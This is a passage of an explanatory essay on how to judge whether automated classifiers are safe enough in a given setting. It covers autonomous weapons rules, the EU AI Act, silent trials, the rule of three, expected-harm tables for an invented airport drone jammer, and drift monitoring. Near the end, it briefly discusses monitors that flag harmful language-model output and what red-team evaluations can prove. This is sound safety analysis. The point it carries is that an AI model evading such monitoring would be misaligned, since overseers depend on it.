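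The positions at the conference resembled the academic dispute. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and the US preferred voluntary norms. Most governments there thought that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states as supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though JURIST describes them as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

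The Swiss ambassador who presided called the outcome a "significant step forward", but the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". For now, no treaty restricts autonomous weapons as a class to particular surroundings. Commanders must apply the general laws of war to each use, which is close to the system that Wood defends.

### Civilian rules that limit use by setting

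The clearest civilian example is the operational design domain of an automated car. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping, which many countries apply, allows the system to run only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing lanes. This keeps away most of the people the car might fail to recognise. The car must also monitor whether it is still within its permitted conditions. If it is about to leave them, it must prompt the driver to take over, and stop if nobody responds.

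Medical regulators define the setting mainly by the patients. The US authorisation of the autonomous eye test IDx-DR covers only adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it names the camera that clinics must use. Limiting the patients narrows the range of base rates, but referrals could still be right far more often at one compliant clinic than at another. US doctors are also generally allowed to use an authorised device on patients outside the stated group.

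The EU's AI Act, which covers a much wider range of uses, requires "high-risk" systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Makers must state in the instructions what that level is and how they measured it. They must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could change the accuracy. Test data must reflect the place and setting in which the system is meant to be used. The high-risk category includes software that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to benefits, but not software that detects financial fraud. The Act exempts military systems.

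These duties were scheduled to start in August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

None of these rules requires anyone to report precision at the local base rate. The lane-keeping regulation relies on technical requirements and tests that a car passes or fails. The AI Act lets makers choose the measure, so a maker could report 99% accuracy from a test in which half of the cases were targets. The Act does not mention base rates, though a regulator could treat a lower base rate as one of the circumstances that makers have to describe.

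The EU's regulation on laboratory tests, such as blood tests, comes closest to imposing a duty to report local precision. It lists positive predictive value among the measures of a test's clinical performance and defines it for "a given population". But that is the population the maker studied, which may differ from a particular hospital's patients. A maker cannot know every customer's base rate, so the duty would have to fall at least partly on the hospital or agency that uses the system. The AI Act requires such users to monitor how a system performs, but not to work out how many of its flags are right.

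### When the surroundings change after activation

A limit on surroundings protects people only while the surroundings stay within it. The ICRC warns that changes can invalidate the commander's legal assessment, and that they become more likely with a larger area, a longer operation or a busier place. Suppose an area contains no civilian vehicles when a commander activates a weapon, and one then enters each square kilometre every 100 hours on average. If the arrivals are independent, the chance that the area stays clear is

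e^(−0.01 × square kilometres × hours)

| Area | Time active | Civilian vehicles expected | Chance that none enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km² | 1 hour | 0.1 | 90% |
| 50 km² | 1 hour | 0.5 | 61% |
| 10 km² | 24 hours | 2.4 | 9% |
| 50 km² | 24 hours | 12 | Less than 0.001% |

In the last case, the rule about civilians would be almost worthless without a limit on area or time, even if the commander had checked carefully at the start. Real vehicles also don't arrive independently of each other. If nearby fighting drives people from their homes, many vehicles may come at once.

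A car can detect rain with a sensor that plays no part in recognising pedestrians. Detecting that civilians have arrived is much harder for a weapon, because it may rely on the same classifier that misclassifies them as targets. If the classifier labels an excavator as a tank, the weapon will register a target and not a breach of its limits. Limits on time or the number of strikes avoid this problem, as do limits on position, unless the enemy fakes the satellite signals.

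Another safeguard is a supervisor who has separate information, such as a view from another aircraft, and can cancel the attack. But one of the main military reasons for autonomy is that the enemy may jam the link to the operator, and jamming also prevents the operator from calling off the weapon. The ICRC proposes that weapons disable themselves when nobody can intervene. A 1907 treaty already required certain naval mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them.

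The error rate can also change while a rule's conditions are still met. Google's mammography software recalled too many women at the London sites, even though they were in the same national screening programme. An approval based only on the type of patient would not have revealed the problem.

A fall in the base rate is even harder to detect from inside the system, because a target that leaves triggers no alarm. If 18 of the 20 tanks drive away, the anti-tank weapon keeps searching, and nearly half of its strikes will hit construction vehicles. Its sensors, software and error rates have not changed, and it is still within the area and time limits its commander set.

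## How to judge whether a particular setting is safe enough

Limits on area, time and type of target help only if the system is right often enough within them, which the operator has to measure on site. There are four steps: count the local targets and look-alikes, estimate the error rate on those look-alikes, calculate the expected harm per day, and change the arrangement if the harm is too high. In the invented example used here, a regional airport wants an improved version of the drone classifier to switch on a radio jammer by itself.

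### Running the system silently

The airport first connects the classifier to its cameras but not to the jammer. Medical researchers call this a *silent trial*, in which a model runs on live cases in the place where it will be used, while staff work as usual without seeing its output. *STEP* (2026) describes the model as frozen, meaning that nobody changes it during the trial.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a failure found this way. A model predicted from ultrasound images which infants' swollen kidneys would need surgery. On images set aside from the original data, it correctly cleared 69% of the kidneys that did not need surgery. In the silent trial, it flagged every kidney. The new patients were younger, but adjusting for age barely helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files, while the new ones included PNG files. Converting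 the PNG files raised the share correctly cleared to 32%, and after retraining, the model correctly cleared 54% in a second silent trial.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025 but no formal guidelines for running them. Few reported checking the model's output against the truth on site. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), one of the reviewers says they want silent trials to become mandatory.

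The airport's trial lasts 60 days, and a telescopic camera films every object closely enough for staff to identify it. At ten seconds per clip, they need about 150 hours to label everything.

| Object | Seen in 60 days | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 12 | 11 | 92% |
| Large birds | 12,000 | 60 | 0.5% |
| Kites and balloons | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| Aircraft, clouds and other objects | 41,400 | 0 | 0% |

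There are 4,500 non-targets per drone, and fewer than one flag in ten is correct. Kites and balloons cause half of the false alarms, although they make up only about 1% of the non-targets. A random sample of 3,000 clips would have been enough to discover these look-alikes, but it would have had an even chance of containing no drones. Random sampling needs far fewer clips to list look-alikes than to measure a very low base rate.

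Even the full count leaves the base rate uncertain. Twelve drones in 60 days is one every five days, but the true average could be anywhere from one every ten days to one every three. Twelve drones are also too few to measure sensitivity, so the airport flies its own drones past the cameras 300 times, using several models in different weather. The classifier flags the drone on 285 of those flights, or 95%.

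A silent trial cannot show how people will react to the alerts. When Penda, a primary care provider in Kenya, introduced an AI system that advised clinicians during visits, their feedback led to changes in its thresholds to prevent alert fatigue. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) also reports that slow computers delayed the advice, a problem earlier testing had not revealed. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) argues that a successful silent run does not by itself justify switching a system on, and that acceptance criteria, named owners and a way to reverse the decision should be settled beforehand.

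### How many clean trials are enough

The classifier raised no false alarms on 41,400 aircraft, clouds and other easy objects, but its true error rate on them may still be above zero. If the rate is q and the trials are independent, the chance of no errors in n trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials without an error, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet had a serious complication with a new procedure.

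For the easy objects, the limit is 3/41,400, or one in 13,800. The airport sees 690 of them a day, so despite the clean record, false alarms could still happen as often as once every 20 days.

The rule also shows how many trials a test needs. With 4,500 non-targets per target, 50% precision requires a false positive rate of at most one in 4,500, even if the classifier never misses a target. Supporting a claim that the rate is this low takes 3 × 4,500, or 13,500, trials on non-targets without a false positive. For 90% precision, it takes 121,500. If one false positive occurs, the test for 50% precision needs about 21,300 trials instead of 13,500.

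A good classifier can easily fail such a test. One with a true error rate of one in 9,000, half the maximum allowed, would get through 13,500 trials without an error only 22% of the time. Anyone planning a test should therefore make it longer and allow for a few errors.

### Repeated views of the same object

Trials are independent only if knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Filming one gull for a minute produces hundreds of images but little more evidence than a single good one. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, faced this problem with software that finds cars in lidar data, the distance measurements from a vehicle's laser scanner. They needed at least 299 independent, error-free trials to choose a threshold that kept errors below 1%. One of their datasets had 6,019 frames, but these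 came from only 150 recordings of about 20 seconds each.

A standard correction divides the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations per object and ρ is the correlation between observations of the same object. Suppose the airport's 12,000 bird sightings were of 400 birds, each seen 30 times, with a correlation of 0.5. The sightings would then be worth only about 770 independent ones, and the true error rate on a new flock could easily be twice the measured 0.5%.

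The correction also depends on the threshold. In an experiment on documents, *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) found that the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for the 95th percentile.

Counting days instead of objects is a simpler precaution. Sixty days without a false alarm on an aircraft imply that such false alarms occur on at most about one day in 20. This assumes only that the days are independent, though several false alarms could still occur on the same day.

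### Calculating the expected harm

The two kinds of error can now be combined:

expected harm per day = false alarms × harm of the action + misses × harm of a miss

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) further divides the expected loss from a failure into the chance of the failure, the chance that it leads to harm and the average severity of that harm. Most drones that the airport misses do nothing, some force it to close the runway, and very rarely one might hit an aircraft. Suppose that missing a drone costs, on average, $20,000 more than jamming it would have. A needless jamming stops flights for ten minutes and costs $3,000, and having a guard look through binoculars costs $10.

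The airport also needs to know how well people do without the machine. Its lookouts spotted 180 of the 300 test flights, or 60%, and they order a needless jamming about once every ten days. For the third row of the table, we assume that a guard who checks each flag dismisses 5% of the flagged drones and confirms 2% of the false alarms.

| Arrangement | Needless jammings per day | Drones missed per day | Expected harm per day |
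|---|---|---|---|
| Lookouts only | 0.1 | 0.08 | $1,900 |
| Classifier jams by itself | 2 | 0.01 | $6,200 |
| Classifier alerts a guard | 0.04 | 0.02 | $530 |

The classifier has the same low precision in the last two rows, but it does three times as much harm as the lookouts it would replace if it controls the jammer, and less than a third as much if a flag only prompts another look. Even if the guard were much worse than assumed and dismissed 30% of the drones, as radiologists did with cancers in the clinic, the expected harm would rise to about $1,480, still less than with lookouts alone.

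The result changes if the action is irreversible. Suppose the airport used an interceptor that could mistakenly bring down a light aircraft, causing $20 million in harm. The silent trial rules out only rates above one such mistake every 20 days, so the harm could still be as high as $1 million a day. To show that the interceptor did less harm than the lookouts, the airport would need about 86 years without such a mistake. It could approve the interceptor only on other grounds, such as a mechanical limit that kept it from firing towards the flight paths.

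As with weapons, machines and people have to be compared in the same surroundings. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes several comparisons between human drivers and Waymo's robotaxis. One found that over 7.1 million miles, the robotaxis had 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than human benchmarks. Another used insurance claims from human drivers, adjusted by zip code to make the surroundings more comparable.

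### Choosing a remedy

The airport could narrow the setting. If all the kites and balloons fly over a beach on one side, it could forbid automatic jamming in that direction. That would halve the false alarms, but the one remaining each day would still cost $3,000, which is more than the lookouts' total cost.

Adding an independent test works better. Suppose a radio receiver detects 95% of drones and picks up a stray signal from 1% of other objects, and its errors are independent of the camera's. If the system jams only when both detect a drone, it jams needlessly once every 50 days, and the expected harm falls to $450 a day. The system is then judging on its own and doing slightly better than the guard. But if one drone in five flew a programmed route without a radio link, the receiver would miss all of them, and the expected harm would rise to about $1,170 a day.

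The classifier could also act only on clear cases and leave the rest to the guard, which is called *selective classification*. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work, and *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) explains the central trade-off, how much coverage (the share of cases decided) one must give up to reach a given accuracy. Suppose 60% of drones score above a much stricter threshold, and a fresh 60-day trial produces no false alarms above it. By the rule of three, the expected harm is at most about $560 a day, much the same as sending every flag to the guard. But with an unreliable guard who dismisses 30% of drones, acting on the clear cases would reduce the harm from $1,480 to at most $910.

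The airport has to test the threshold in a new trial because it would have chosen that threshold for its clean record in the first trial. Abstaining can also be unfair when the cases are people. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that systems that abstain may defer more often on certain groups, whose members would then wait longer for a decision.

Finally, the airport could make the automatic response less drastic. A milder response that stopped drones equally well would do less harm than the lookouts if each false alarm cost less than about $850. Holding the next take-off for a minute might cost that little, but it would protect only one aircraft and leave the drone in the air.

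### Guaranteed false alarm rates

Some methods set the threshold so that the false positive rate stays below a chosen limit. Picking a threshold that meets the limit on a sample is unreliable, because the sample's false positive rate can be lower than the true rate by chance. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) reports a test of this approach on 1,000 simulated datasets. With a limit of 5%, the true rate exceeded the limit about half the time.

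One method scores a held-back set of non-targets and sets the threshold high enough that the true false-alarm rate has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the limit. With 54,000 independent non-targets and a limit of one in 4,500, it allows only six to score above the threshold, whereas simply matching the limit in the sample would allow 12. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) points out that this method doesn't require knowing how harmful each kind of error is, unlike choosing a threshold to minimise expected harm.

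A system can keep to its false alarm rate and still miss many targets, as with radar in rain. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) calibrated alarms for harmful output from language models. False alarms stayed within the limit in both of their tests of harmful output. A detector trained for the task caught close to 100% of harmful conversations, but a general one caught less than 80%.

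The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the held-back ones. Patel and Jung tested this assumption by choosing a threshold in clear weather to keep the share of wrong detections in an average frame below 10%, then applying it in rain, where the share reached about 17%. The software's scores separated right from wrong detections as well as before, but wrong detections had become more common. When each recording is counted as one observation, there were too few to prove that the limit had been broken. The thresholds that still met a 1% limit after conditions changed each rejected at least 71% of the correct detections.

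No method can remove the assumption entirely. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that a guarantee against arbitrary changes requires either an assumption about how the world changes or a system that can decline to act. For the airport, if the trial took place in summer, this means switching off automatic jamming in snow.

### Monitoring for drift and suspending use

Surroundings also change gradually, which engineers call *drift*. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) notes that confirmed outcomes often arrive late or never, so many monitors watch only the inputs or the classifier's scores. In a simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), precision fell from 78% to below 70%, but no such monitor reliably detected the drop. When confirmed outcomes arrived a month late, a monitor that used them also raised no alarm during the roughly five weeks simulated.

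The airport can find out within a day whether each jamming was needed by having staff review the recording. With the camera and receiver together, it expects one needless jamming every 50 days. It could suspend automatic jamming after three needless jammings in one month. The chance of a suspension in any given month is 2% if the error rate has not changed and 94% if it has risen tenfold. Over a year with no change in the error rate, the chance of at least one unnecessary suspension is 24%. The airport can accept that, because during a suspension a guard simply goes back to checking the flags.

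The airport also flies 20 test drones a month, because counting needless jammings doesn't show how many drones the system misses. It should miss about two of the 20, and six or more misses would be another reason to suspend it. A fall in the base rate takes the longest to detect. Even if drones stopped coming altogether, the airport would have to wait 15 days to be 95% confident that they had become rarer.

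Staff should decide in advance what happens after a suspension. The title of *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) names three possible responses. Retraining, the most tempting of the three, produces a new classifier whose error rates nobody has measured. Srivastava proposes giving each piece of evidence an expiry date and a list of what it depends on. A new camera would then invalidate the airport's false alarm figures but not its count of drones.

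### Objections to the method

Even if the airport doesn't know the base rate in advance, it can calculate how wrong its estimate would have to be to change the decision. Letting the camera alone control the jammer would beat the lookouts only if drones came more than about 0.8 times a day, which is four times the measured rate and well above the plausible range. Plausible errors in the estimate therefore wouldn't change the decision. However, an airport preparing for a first attack has no past incidents to count.

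For very rare events, testing may never settle whether a setting is safe enough. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much we could learn from a language model giving 100,000 harmless answers in a row. If the suspected rate of harmful answers is below about one in 70,000, this result would not even halve the odds that the model has the suspected rate rather than a rate half as high. Kaur concludes that the case for safety must then rest on other kinds of evidence.

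A silent trial cannot show how opponents will adapt, because they have nothing to respond to until the jammer is live. Someone could then attach cheap transmitters to balloons and close the airport at will. Deliberately attacking the system tests for this better than running the trial for more ordinary days. Kaur gives the example of an attack that would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed attempt is then as informative as about 4,400 clean trials of an ordinary test for a one-in-1,000 failure. But those two percentages are hard to know, and they may differ for a new kind of attack. In any case, a cap on jammings per day would limit the damage.

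Harms are also hard to price, and Srivastava refuses to convert non-monetary harms into money. Often it is enough to estimate how many times worse one harm is than the other. Letting the camera jam drones on its own would be better than alerting a guard only if missing a drone were more than about 200 times as harmful as jamming needlessly. People who disagree about the price of either harm may still agree that the ratio is lower than that. This method helps less when different people bear the two harms, as when a benefit agency saves money and an eligible family loses its income.

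Confining a system also has drawbacks. During the 60-day trial, the airport forgoes the $1,450 a day that the camera and receiver would have saved, or $87,000 in total. Confining automated cars could lead to avoidable deaths. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation by the research organisation RAND, which again follows the rule of three. Cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they match the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. RAND estimates that Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, which at that rate means over 30,000 deaths, so a long delay could mean many avoidable deaths if the cars were safer.

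Crashes with injuries are common enough to compare after a few million miles, so the robotaxi studies could reach a result early. But 7.1 million miles without a death would only show that the death rate was below about 39 times the human rate. A regulator who approves the cars at that point has to assume that fewer injuries also mean fewer deaths.
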